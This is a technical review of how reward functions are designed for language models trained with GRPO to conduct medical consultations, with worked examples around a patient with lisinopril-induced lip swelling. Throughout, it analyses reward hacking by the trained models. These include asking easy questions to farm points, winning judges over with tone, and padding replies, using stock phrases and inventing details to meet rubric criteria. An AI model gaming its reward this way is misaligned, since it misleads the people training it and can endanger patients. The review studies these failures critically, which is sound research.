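With GRPO, the simulated patient answers even questions that the doctor model has only just started to ask, and each one receives a score. A score for the final diagnosis alone gives little information about any single question, so several research groups add turn-level rewards, though they disagree about which questions to reward. The simplest approach gives a point for every question that the patient can answer.

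### A point for every answer

Feng and colleagues built DoctorAgent-RL from Qwen2.5-7B and three collections of real online consultations in Chinese, which a language model translated into English. The resulting dataset had 8,086 training cases and 2,082 test cases across eight disease groups. For the 1,000 consultations used in SFT, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote out the reasoning behind each of the doctor's questions.

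In the second stage, the doctor model was trained with GRPO in conversations with a simulated patient, also played by Qwen2.5-7B. The real consultations recorded only the symptoms that came up, so a language model added others that fitted the diagnosis. This lets the simulated patient answer more questions, but it may also make the case more typical than the real one was.

Each practice consultation had a random limit of 2 to 10 turns, and the doctor model received a reminder of how many were left. The reward was the sum of these points:

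| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis and recommendation | 5 × (overlap of diagnosis + overlap of recommendation) |
| Question that the patient answers | +1 |
| Question that the patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| Turn in the wrong format | −2 |
| No diagnosis within the limit | −5 |

Overlap is a word-level F1 score, which is 1 if the model's text and the reference text contain the same words and 0 if they share none. A perfect diagnosis therefore earns 5 points, and a perfect recommendation earns another 5.

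In a ten-turn consultation, the doctor model can ask nine questions and use the last turn for its diagnosis. Nine answered questions earn 9 points, almost as much as a perfect diagnosis and a perfect recommendation together. If the model asks a tenth question and never gives a diagnosis, it finishes with 10 − 5 = 5 points. A model that names the right disease immediately but gives a recommendation that shares no words with the reference also gets 5.

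The doctor model scores highest by using up its turns and then giving the right diagnosis, because the reward doesn't penalise the number of questions. An answered question earns one point and an unanswered one loses two, so asking another raises the expected score whenever the chance of an answer is above two-thirds. Suppose the doctor model learns from its third question that the woman with swollen lips takes lisinopril. Her airway is narrowing, but the model could collect six more points by asking easy questions before sending her to hospital.

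GRPO limits this incentive because it compares attempts at the same case. If all attempts have the same limit and nearly reach it by asking answerable questions, their points for questions largely cancel out, so the diagnosis determines which attempts training reinforces. The incentive is greatest when some attempts ask many more questions than others.

Scoring by word overlap can give a correct answer no credit and a wrong answer partial credit. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same condition but share no words, so one earns nothing when the reference is the other. "Bacterial pneumonia" earns 2.5 points when the right answer is "viral pneumonia". If the reference recommendation is "stop taking lisinopril", the advice "do not stop taking lisinopril" has an overlap of 0.75 and earns 3.75 points. Feng and colleagues chose a fixed rule to prevent reward exploitation, and such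 a rule is harder to exploit than a judge model, but it also rewards some dangerous mistakes.

### Fewer questions after reinforcement learning

In the test, a judge model compared the meaning of each diagnosis and recommendation with the reference, so the score does not depend on matching wording. DoctorAgent-RL scored 53.9 out of 100, higher than all the general and medical models in the comparison. Its score was 5.5% lower without SFT and 6.5% lower without reinforcement learning.

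The version with SFT alone used the most turns. This suggests that the points for answered questions did not dominate the reinforcement learning, since they would have encouraged longer consultations. Feng and colleagues believe the SFT-only version had memorised sequences of questions without learning why doctors ask them. The penalty for refused questions may also have shortened consultations in the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The version without SFT used the fewest turns, so a point per answer was not enough to turn a model that seldom asked questions into a thorough one.

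These results are evidence against the worst form of the shortcut, but they don't rule out the shortcut altogether. A model can ask fewer questions than the SFT version and still waste several on things any patient can answer. The study did not include a version trained without the points for questions, which would have shown their effect directly.

Varying the turn limit randomly during training helped the model adapt to different limits in testing. Training with a fixed limit lowered the score by only 1.2% in tests with that same limit, but the model kept to the number of turns it had practised even when the test limit was different. With the random limit, the score rose quickly over the first few extra turns and then levelled off.

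A random turn limit teaches a doctor model to fit its questions into the turns it is given, but not to decide for itself that it knows enough, which matters more for a patient whose airway may be closing. The amount a model can ask in one turn also varies. DoctorAgent-RL must ask one question at a time, whereas the doctor model in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) asks about two to four related items at once. The TrustMed-RL model's prompt also includes a count of how many answers in a row have added nothing new, which gives it a reason to stop that depends on the patient.

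### A judge model for every turn

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to score every turn, because a question can be easy to answer and still be bad. The doctor, simulated patient and judge all started as Qwen3-8B, and the consultations had up to ten turns.

The judge model scores each of the doctor's turns from −5 to +5 on eight criteria. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each have a weight of 1. Information gathering has a weight of 0.8, completeness and agreement with the reference 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The weighted average, divided by 5, is the reward for the turn. At the end of the consultation, a correct diagnosis earns a further reward of 1 and a partly correct one earns 0.5.

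A negative mark for safety overrides all other marks and sets the reward for the turn at −1. A negative mark for reasoning or accuracy sets it at −0.75. Without this veto, a reply with −1 for safety and full marks on everything else would earn 0.81, so politeness could make up for unsafe advice.

Under these weights, a question can still score well if it is kind and safe but elicits no information. A question that gets 0 for information gathering and full marks for everything else earns 0.87. A strict judge would probably mark it down for completeness too, but empathy and humility together count for more than information gathering. If the rewards for the turns and the diagnosis are added together, ten pleasant turns can earn far more than the right diagnosis.

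Lai and colleagues describe GRPO as a contrast between one good reply and a group of worse ones. Their formula contains rewards but none of the doctor model's probabilities, so it could not train the doctor model by itself. In an appendix, they describe the usual method, which compares whole consultations. The difference matters because only a comparison of replies to the same conversation gives each question its own credit.

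Doctor-R1 also stores past turns that earned high rewards. Before each reply, a search program finds 30 similar situations in the store, another model ranks them, and up to two are added to the doctor model's prompt with the doctor's replies. In one example, a four-year-old boy had crying fits and did not follow instructions. The search returned a case of ringing in the ears and poor concentration, and the doctor model asked about the boy's hearing, which turned out to be the problem.

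The table shows results on two tests. HealthBench, from OpenAI, scores replies in medical conversations against physicians' criteria. MAQuE has its own simulated patients, and its coverage score measures how much of the relevant history the model's questions cover.

| Model | HealthBench | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE coverage | MAQuE empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.1 | 49 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
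| Doctor-R1 without rewards for turns | 32.6 | 52 | 36.1 | 63.2 |
| Doctor-R1 without the store | 31.7 | 56 | 34.5 | 82.2 |
| Doctor-R1 | 36.3 | 60 | 38.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2 | 60 | 46.0 | 75.2 |

The turn-level rewards improved every score in the table, but their largest effect by far was on tone, as expected from the weights. Empathy more than doubled, while coverage rose by only five points. GPT-4.1 matched Doctor-R1's accuracy with much better coverage.

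Part of the gain in accuracy may not come from asking better questions. Training also raised the model's score on 200 medical exam questions, which involve no conversation, from 63.5% to 83.5%. A doctor model that improves this much at answering from a full description will probably also do better with a partial one.

Choosing past turns from the store at random lowered Doctor-R1's HealthBench score to 22.0, below that of the untrained model. The veto appears to have made the model safer, because without it the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. But in a test of 500 cases, that is nine replies instead of four, and the team's own evaluator classified them.

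Lai and colleagues also report that GRPO scored higher than PPO on HealthBench, at 36.3 against 33.2. This comparison is unreliable because all 13 figures for the PPO version are identical to those for a version of Doctor-R1 with a simpler search of the store. One of the two rows is probably a mistake.

### Rewarding the facts that matter

The reward in Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, depends on what the doctor model learns from each answer. They break multiple-choice exam cases into single facts and show the doctor model only some of them at the start. After each answer, the doctor model writes a summary of what it knows about the patient, and another model checks which facts the summary contains. The reward for question $t$ is

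$$\text{SIG}(q_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[\mathbf{1}(f_i \in U_t) - \mathbf{1}(f_i \in U_{t-1})\big],$$

where $U_t$ is the summary after answer $t$, and $\mathbf{1}(f_i \in U_t)$ is 1 if it contains fact $f_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ depends on how much the fact helps the doctor model find the correct answer.

The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. For each fact, the method calculates how much adding that fact raises the log probability the doctor model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over every order in which the facts could arrive. The program estimates this average by sampling random orders until the estimates settle.

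For example, suppose the doctor model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 10% when it knows only that the woman's lips are swollen. Learning only that she takes lisinopril raises this to 20%. Learning only that she has no hives leaves it at 10%, but learning both facts raises it to 80%.

| Fact | Gain if it comes first | Gain if it comes second | Shapley value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
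| She takes lisinopril | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 2/3 |
| She has no hives | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value gives credit to the absence of hives, which seems worthless alone, because it becomes important once the doctor model has been told about the lisinopril. Ding and colleagues tested Shapley values by adding irrelevant facts, such as the patient's zodiac sign, to 100 cases. Shapley values ranked a relevant fact first in 96% of them, compared with 80% for a method that tests each fact separately.

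The last column is $e$ raised to the power of each Shapley value, scaled so that the weights add up to one. This step weakens the method, because a fact with a Shapley value of zero still gets a positive weight. If the case also mentioned the woman's hair colour, the three weights would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Ten such useless facts would together outweigh the two useful ones. This is a bigger problem for hospital records, which contain many irrelevant details, than for exam cases, which contain few.

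These rewards are capped, unlike the points in DoctorAgent-RL. The facts in a case are worth 1 in total, however many questions the doctor model asks, and a correct answer counted for twice as much in the main experiments. ProMed also divides part of the reward for a correct answer among the questions, in proportion to the weight of the facts each one reveals, so a question that reveals nothing earns no reward. Each question then has its own advantage in GRPO.

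The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the study's three models. MedQA is a set of exam cases in English, and CMB is a set in Chinese.

| Training | MedQA, 1.7B | CMB, 1.7B | MedQA, 8B | CMB, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 29.0 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on selected consultations | 37.6 | 45.7 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| + DPO | 38.1 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| + GRPO, outcome reward only | 37.6 | 46.6 | 54.6 | 51.4 |
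| + ProMed's rewards | 39.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 59.3 |

Adding a reward for facts to the outcome reward raised scores in every comparison, by 1.0 to 2.3 points on MedQA and by 1.5 to 7.9 on CMB, though the smaller gains are within the reported margins of error. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect consultations made all three models worse on CMB. When the eight-billion-parameter model skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning, it scored 35.6% on MedQA, lower than it scored without any training.

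The doctor model could see the possible answers while it chose its questions, although a real patient doesn't come with a list of possible diagnoses. On the MedQA test, the model trained on CMB got 57.5% right with the options and only 25.4% without them. Training had added 17 points to the score with the options and 5 points to the score without them.

Training also made the model more likely to ask unnecessary questions. In a test with everyday questions, it recognised 34% of the clear ones as clear, down from 48% before training. Ding and colleagues call this caution desirable in medicine, but that is true only if the extra questions place little burden on the patient.

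They also made the trained model follow a standard order for medical interviews, starting with current symptoms, then past illnesses, family and social history, and finally a general review. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 52.8% on CMB and from 57.5% to 52.4% on MedQA. The training had produced an order of questioning that suits exam cases but that a physician may not find easy to follow or check.

### Better credit with an outcome reward alone

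The gains from ProMed could come from rewarding facts or from giving each question its own credit. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much per-question credit can achieve without rewards for facts. Its doctor model earns 3 points for choosing the correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. It gets no reward for asking questions, and it can ask at most seven because it has eight turns.

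At each turn, the doctor model generates four replies. A second network, the critic, estimates how many points the consultation will earn after each. If the estimates vary widely, or don't fit the critic's estimate for the conversation so far, training continues with all four replies. Otherwise it usually continues with one chosen at random. The credit for a question is the critic's estimate after the patient's answer minus its estimate before the question. Xiong and colleagues had proposed such a network to correct DPO for luck. Here a lucky answer still raises the credit for the question, but this should average out over many consultations.

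An eight-billion-parameter model answered 53.8% of MedQA questions correctly after SFT alone and 57.9% after SFT and GRPO. It reached 64.1% with ATPO and 61.8% with a simpler method that tries two replies at every turn and has no critic. All three reinforcement learning methods used the correctness of the final answer as their reward, so most of ATPO's improvement over GRPO came from comparing replies to the same conversation.

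During training, the share of questions that the simulated patient could answer rose steadily, although no reward depended on it. An unanswerable question uses up one of only seven chances to learn something, so the turn limit already discourages such questions. DoctorAgent-RL's extra point for every answer may therefore be unnecessary.

An outcome reward still gives a lucky guess the full 3 points, and the answer options make guessing easier. Zou and colleagues found that a model can raise its score in this kind of test while relying less on the patient's answers. The growing share of answerable questions suggests this did not happen here, but a test that replaced the patient's answers with "Unknown" would be more convincing.

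### A list of essential questions

Medical staff can also decide in advance what a doctor ought to ask. In *MedDDC-Eval*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had 15 medical annotators list the most important questions for each of several thousand Chinese hospital cases. They then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 912 of the cases, with a limit of seven turns. One part of the reward depended on how many of the listed questions the doctor model asked, and another on whether the finished history led to the right diagnosis. The reward also discouraged repeated questions and wrong formats.

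Their test separates asking from diagnosing. A single language model makes the diagnosis from the history each doctor model has collected, so a doctor model can't make up for poor questions with good guesses. Changing only the model that read the histories moved diagnostic scores by 2 to 19 points and, in one of the two test sets, reversed 36% of the comparisons between pairs of doctor models. Rankings based on each model's own diagnosis, like most of those above, can therefore be weak evidence of which model asks better questions.

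| Training | Diagnosis, hospital cases | Questions, hospital cases | Diagnosis, online cases | Questions, online cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 48.1 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Both rewards | 44.6 | 57.2 | 41.8 | 52.6 |
| Without the reward for diagnosis | 36.4 | 53.2 | 35.3 | 50.1 |
| Without the reward for questions | 38.8 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 50.3 |

All scores are F1 scores out of 100, so a model loses marks for asking questions that are not on the list as well as for omitting ones that are. Both rewards helped, but on hospital cases, removing the reward for diagnosis reduced coverage of essential questions more than removing the reward for those questions did. Each version was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

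The two scores were almost unrelated in individual consultations, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.10. A doctor model often asked the listed questions without obtaining a history that led to the right diagnosis, and it sometimes obtained a useful history while skipping many of them. Someone writing the list in advance can't know which answer will change the direction of the consultation.

Real doctors' behaviour could supply a more flexible list. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) uses records of conversations with human experts to infer what information the expert was looking for at each point, and trains a model to seek the same information. This avoids the probability estimates needed to calculate information gain. It assumes that experienced professionals ask the questions with the highest information gain, so the model would learn any habit they have of asking too little.

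### Two questions under five rewards

The differences are easiest to see with two questions for the woman with swollen lips. One, whether she has any pets, is irrelevant. The other is whether she can breathe and swallow normally, and she can. In this comparison, the simulated patient can answer both.

| System | Do you have any pets? | Can you breathe and swallow normally? | Shortcut left open |
|---|---|---|---|
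| DoctorAgent-RL | 1 point | 1 point | Easy questions until the turns run out |
| Doctor-R1 | Possibly a good mark, if polite and harmless | Probably a good mark | Sounding kind and careful |
| ProMed | A small reward if the case lists the fact | A small reward if the case lists the fact | Leaving out safety questions |
| ATPO | About zero | About zero | Guessing from the options |
| Model trained by Zhang and colleagues | A deduction, unless listed | Full credit, if listed | Working through a standard list |

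ProMed and ATPO give the question about breathing little or no credit, because a normal answer does little to identify lisinopril as the cause. In an exam case, even trouble breathing might not change the correct option. To reflect the danger, the reward would have to depend on how urgently the doctor must act as well as on the diagnosis.

A judge model or a list can give credit for the question whatever the answer is. With either, the opposite risk is that a doctor model learns to ask about breathing in every consultation, even one about a sore toe. DoctorAgent-RL's reward doesn't distinguish between the two questions.

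None of the studies reports how often its trained model took the shortcut listed in the last column. ProMed and ATPO at least keep the cruder shortcuts from earning extra reward. ProMed caps the reward for facts, and ATPO limits the number of turns and gives no points for using them.

### Training and testing with the same patient

DoctorAgent-RL was trained and mainly tested with the same simulated patient, apart from a small trial with real patients. The same is true of the model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Only the test cases were new, so part of the improvement may come from adapting to that simulated patient.

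Ding and colleagues, who developed ProMed, and Cao and colleagues, who developed ATPO, checked for this by changing the simulated patient after training. ProMed scored 55.6% on MedQA with the patient model used in training and between 56.2% and 57.2% with three others. Giving the patient a personality raised the score to 58.2%. ATPO's score changed from 64.1% to 63.9% when Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3-8B as the patient. These results are good signs that the doctor models had not merely adapted to one simulated patient's style.

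But the test changed only the language model playing the patient. Every replacement answered from the same list of facts and, under ATPO's instructions, had to use a fixed sentence when the list contained no answer. In ATPO's published example, the parent of a baby with repeated infections reports that an X-ray showed no thymic shadow, which few parents could do. A doctor model that has learned to expect such answers would pass the test whichever language model played the patient.

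Results from other research groups are less favourable. Feng and colleagues report a HealthBench score of 22.3 for DoctorAgent-RL, whereas Lai and colleagues measured 15.8 on 500 English cases, although GPT-4.1 did the marking both times. The choice of cases may explain part of the gap. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Doctor-R1 covered fewer of the essential questions on hospital cases than any of the other seven models. It scored 40.3, against 48.1 for the untrained Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is four times as large as Doctor-R1 and the cases were in Chinese, so the result does not show that the training did harm. Still, a doctor model that gets high marks for its questions from one judge can miss much of what another group of medical staff considers essential.

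## Scoring the whole consultation against a rubric

A consultation can reach the right diagnosis and still be dangerous. A doctor model might correctly identify lisinopril as the cause of the woman's swollen lips, then tell her to see her own doctor next week. It might never ask whether she can breathe normally, or might replace lisinopril with another ACE inhibitor. An outcome reward for the diagnosis would be the same in all these cases. No simple program can check whether medical advice is safe or kind, the way one can check the answer to a maths problem. Some developers therefore use a rubric reward, in which a judge model checks the consultation against a list of criteria.

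Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, trained two medical models this way. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, describe the earlier one, and Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe its successor. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ between −10 and 10, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. The judge model sets $a_i$ to 1 if the criterion applies to the consultation and to 0 if it doesn't. In Baichuan-M3, the reward is

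$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

which is 1 if the consultation meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes. A rubric for the woman with swollen lips might look like this, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sends her to an emergency department now | +10 |
| Tells her to stop taking lisinopril | +8 |
| Asks whether she can breathe and swallow normally | +6 |
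| Tells her to avoid ibuprofen | +2 |
| Recommends another ACE inhibitor | −10 |

A consultation that does everything right except send her to hospital scores (16 + 10)/36, or 0.72. One that sends her straight to hospital and does nothing else scores (10 + 10)/36, or 0.56. GRPO would therefore favour the first consultation, though it is more dangerous, because the smaller items are together worth more points than the hospital referral that could save her life.

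### A new rubric for every situation

Physicians can't write a separate rubric for every case in a large training set, so the developers of Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter model, trained a rubric generator that writes criteria for new situations. Medical experts first chose the main areas to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy. A language model then proposed criteria for each case, and the experts selected the most suitable ones and set their weights. The developers expanded this collection with language models and trained the generator on it.

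On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time. But the model comparing them counted two criteria as agreeing if they belonged to the same area of assessment, so a criterion about asking after a patient's breathing might match one about asking after her pets, since both concern the history. The figure is therefore better evidence that the generator covers the right areas than that it picks the right details.

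The judge model also made mistakes with negative criteria, which describe errors a reply might contain. It often judged whether the reply was good instead of whether it matched the description of the error. The developers wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria to reduce these mistakes.

The simulated patient combines real, de-identified medical records with a personality type and a social background. A patient with little money, for example, may refuse an expensive treatment. Small language models needed little enough compute to use in training, but they tended to reveal information unprompted, contradict the record or end the conversation at the wrong time. The developers therefore split the work between three components. One generates the patient's replies, another checks the facts against the record, and a third determines when the conversation should end.

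Baichuan-M2 is trained with what the company's paper calls a "dynamic verifier system", which scores individual replies rather than complete consultations. After each exchange with the simulated patient, the developers extract a fragment of the conversation, generate a rubric for it and score the doctor model's next reply. A good question is therefore not penalised for a bad diagnosis six turns later. The disadvantage is that the score depends on how the judge model rates the question, regardless of what the question later leads to. The developers chose fragments partly because the simulated conversations sometimes became repetitive or the two sides swapped roles. They planned to extend the method to whole consultations.

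Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on the hardest 1,000 conversations in HealthBench. GPT-5, which scored 46.2, was the only other model above 32 at the time. But HealthBench tests a single reply to an existing conversation, so a high score does not show that a model can conduct a consultation from the beginning.

### Higher scores, worse replies

*Baichuan-M2* reports that the model's replies began to "cover everything" during training. The rubric probably caused this, rather than GRPO's own length bias, because the developers had removed both divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. They added a bonus of $4/\sqrt{L}$ for a reply of $L$ tokens, given only when the reply and its group already scored well. A 400-token reply gets a bonus of 0.20, and a 1,600-token reply gets 0.10. Replies became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench continued to rise.

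The bonus did not solve the wider problem. The developers concede in *Baichuan-M3* that their earlier method was very prone to reward exploitation. The model became wordy, used defensive stock phrases and invented details to gain points. The developers blame the rubrics, which were predictable because they were based only on the patient's question and stayed the same throughout training.

Several studies have since measured this kind of exploitation, mostly in single replies to medical questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with two judge models and checked the results with a panel of three stronger ones. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two, all three panel models rejected 39% of these criteria early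 in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements the reply never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For example, such a judge might give full credit for "asks for the name and dose of the pill" when the doctor model had asked only for the name.

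Better judging reduces these errors, but it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the replies of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4%. With training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something in the reply, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance explains the decline, but they did not test this by changing the rubrics.

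*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics, then measured how many case-specific criteria the replies covered and how well they met separate criteria on which physicians had agreed. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The replies became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

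The researchers detected this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's replies to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

Shortening the trained model's replies by 42% did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone did not explain the problem. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping the criteria, so that the model earned points for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. This is good evidence that adding up separate points caused part of the harm, although language models,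 not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria.

In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a rubric reward shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, so rubrics do not always make replies longer. *Health-SCORE* warns that a short answer can still exploit the score, for example with repetitive or templated content.

In a consultation, a doctor model can raise its score by asking more questions as well as by writing more text. Training Baichuan-M3 with GRPO and a score for the whole consultation steadily raised its rubric score, but the model also asked more redundant questions. By contrast, Murphy and Saenz found that with an outcome reward and a penalty for each question, the doctor model asked too few questions.

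### Making the score harder to exploit

Grouping criteria would reverse the result for the woman with swollen lips. Suppose one group contains the referral, the instruction to stop lisinopril and the ban on another ACE inhibitor, weighing 28 in total. Another contains the question about breathing and the advice about ibuprofen, weighing 8 in total. A consultation that omits only the referral loses the whole first group and scores 8/36, or 0.22, instead of 0.72. But a consultation that only refers her to hospital scores 0, because it completes neither group. Grouping prevents minor items from making up for a missing referral, but gives no credit for the most important step alone.

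The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also attaches a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care. This slightly improved coverage and raised the small model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers say the untrained model scored well on those criteria by giving cautious answers that met few of the other requirements.

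Another remedy is to subtract points for incorrect content. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared yes-or-no scoring with a three-way version that does this. Yes-or-no scoring produced higher rewards in training (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3, against 51.5) and longer replies.

Baichuan-M3 has a more elaborate fact check. One model divides each reply into separate claims, and another searches medical sources to decide whether each claim is supported, refuted or uncertain. If the penalty depended only on the share of false claims, a model could lower it by adding true but useless ones. The developers therefore merge similar claims and weight each by how closely it resembles a sentence in the reply. They intend the weight to reflect importance, but a wrong dose and a wrong historical date could both closely match their sentences and so both get a high weight.

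The fact penalty also depends on the rubric score. The program multiplies it by almost 0 at a rubric score of 0.75, by a half at 0.85 and by almost 1 at 0.95, so false claims in a mediocre reply incur almost no penalty. The developers want the model to learn medical reasoning before strict checking makes it too cautious.

The fact check cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. A fixed penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but lowered the score much more.

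The developers also add criteria during training to make the rubric less predictable. A program searches high-scoring replies for hidden faults and drafts new criteria, which human experts check. The developers add a new criterion only if the model often violates it, and remove it once the violations stop. This targets the exploitation directly, but *Baichuan-M3* does not test it separately from the other changes.

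For consultations, Baichuan-M3 penalises individual turns. Let $R$ be the rubric score for the doctor model's questioning, and let $\gamma_j$ be 1 for an acceptable turn and lower for a faulty one. The advantage of turn $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group's scores before any penalties. Suppose a consultation scores 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An acceptable turn has an advantage of +1.0. A repeated question, with $\gamma_j = 0.1$, has an advantage of −5.3, and a stiffly worded one, with $\gamma_j = 0.9$, has +0.3.

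Penalising individual turns partly solves the credit assignment problem. It singles out a bad question in a good consultation, but gives the decisive question no more credit than any other acceptable one. In the developers' comparison, penalising the whole consultation and penalising individual turns both reduced repetition, but the whole-consultation penalty made the questioning much less logical, while the per-turn penalty kept the conversation coherent.

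Baichuan-M3 is also trained on consultations in four stages: questioning, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and only outputs above a quality threshold carry over to the next. This keeps early mistakes from disrupting later training, but gives the model little practice at recovering from a poorly taken history. The simulated patients are more passive than Baichuan-M2's because patients who took the initiative made training unstable. A quarter of the training conversations start in the middle, after the patient has interrupted with a question.

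The developers tested Baichuan-M3 on ScanBench, their own set of 303 simulated cases, each with a checklist of about 29 items to ask about. The model scored 74.9 for its questioning, 12.4 points above the next-best model and more than 20 above a group of experienced physicians. It also scored 75.8 for recognising risks, against the physicians' 40.1. However, this scoring favours a model trained to cover checklists, because a physician who correctly stops after ten questions loses marks for the other items.

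### ResidencyRL's reward

Liévin and colleagues point out that both Baichuan models learn from a fragment or a stage instead of the whole encounter. Their system, ResidencyRL, published by Google in August 2026, uses GRPO with a single score for everything from the greeting to the clinical notes. The doctor model starts as Gemini 3.5 Flash and trains on about 57,000 generated cases. Some are routine, some contain a hidden important fact, and some are adversarial; for example, the patient plays down an emergency or demands unsafe treatment.

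A consultation can last up to 60 dialogue turns. The doctor model can also take up to eight actions outside the conversation, such as submitting a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan or notes for a clinician. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compares the consultation with the hidden case. It scores the consultation on different parts of the rubric in separate calls, so that a warm tone is less likely to influence the drug safety score.

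The reward is

$$R = 3\left[\tfrac{3}{9}M + \tfrac{2}{9}D + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(H + C + N + S)\right] - P.$$

The letters in brackets stand for marks between 0 and 1, and $P$ is the total penalty, which can't exceed 3. The final reward therefore lies between −3 and 3.

| Part of the consultation | Weight | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan ($M$) | 3/9 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis ($D$) | 2/9 | 0.67 |
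| History ($H$) | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Communication ($C$) | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Clinical notes ($N$) | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Conversational style ($S$) | 1/9 | 0.33 |

| Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Recommends something contraindicated or harmful | 3 |
| Invents clinical information | 2 |
| Reveals the clinician's management plan to the patient | 2 |
| Creates another safety problem | 1 |
| Misses a red flag (adversarial cases) | 3 |
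| Assigns too low an urgency (adversarial cases) | 3 |
| Takes an action the case forbids (adversarial cases) | 3 |
| Omits a critical question (adversarial cases) | 2 |
| Makes a formatting error | 0.5 each |
| Fails to end the encounter properly | 0.5 |
| Talks for too long | 0.1 at 30 turns, rising to 1.0 at 40 |

The large penalties keep good manners from making up for a dangerous mistake. A consultation that misses a red flag in an adversarial case can score no higher than 0. The limit on $P$ weakens this protection after the first serious failure, because a doctor model that has already missed the red flag gets no further penalty for also recommending a harmful drug.

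The protection is also weaker in routine cases, which have no specific penalty for a missed red flag or too low an urgency. Urgency carries a fifth of the marks for management, so getting it completely wrong directly loses 0.20 points, compared with 0.17 for completely robotic questioning. A judge would probably also lower the marks for the plan's safety and overall quality, which are worth another 0.50, and might treat the advice as harmful, but the total loss then depends on the judge's discretion.

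Liévin and colleagues added the penalty for long conversations because the doctor model otherwise went through every possible symptom instead of following up likely diagnoses. The reward still encourages long consultations, because a question asked before turn 30 carries no penalty and may earn marks for the history. Between 30 and 40 turns, each additional turn lowers the reward by about 0.09 points, slightly more than the 0.08 available for each of the four areas of the history.

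The doctor model's consultations lengthened accordingly, from a median of about 18 turns to 23 by training step 100, and some passed 30 turns despite the length penalty. Scores for history-taking started lowest and rose fastest.

### Sixteen turns about swollen lips

The woman with swollen lips appears in a published example from this training. The doctor model asks for her name, age and sex, then why she has come. In its third message, it asks whether she has trouble breathing, and in its fourth, it asks about her tongue and swallowing. It then asks when the swelling started, whether it itches and whether she has hives.

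In its eighth message, the doctor model asks the patient about her medicines, particularly any for blood pressure. When she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", it asks for the exact name, and she says lisinopril. The doctor model has checked early for immediate danger and followed up a vague answer, the two skills the case is meant to teach.

It then sends six more messages asking about previous swelling, ibuprofen, stomach pain, allergies, family history, pregnancy, smoking and recent dental work. Several of these questions earn marks for the history, and some could help to rule out another cause, but none is likely to change the decision to stop lisinopril and send her to hospital.

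The doctor model often asks two questions at once, and the simulated patient answers only the first. The doctor model repeats its unanswered question about ibuprofen but never returns to the one about swelling in the patient's family, although its list of possible diagnoses includes a hereditary form of swelling.

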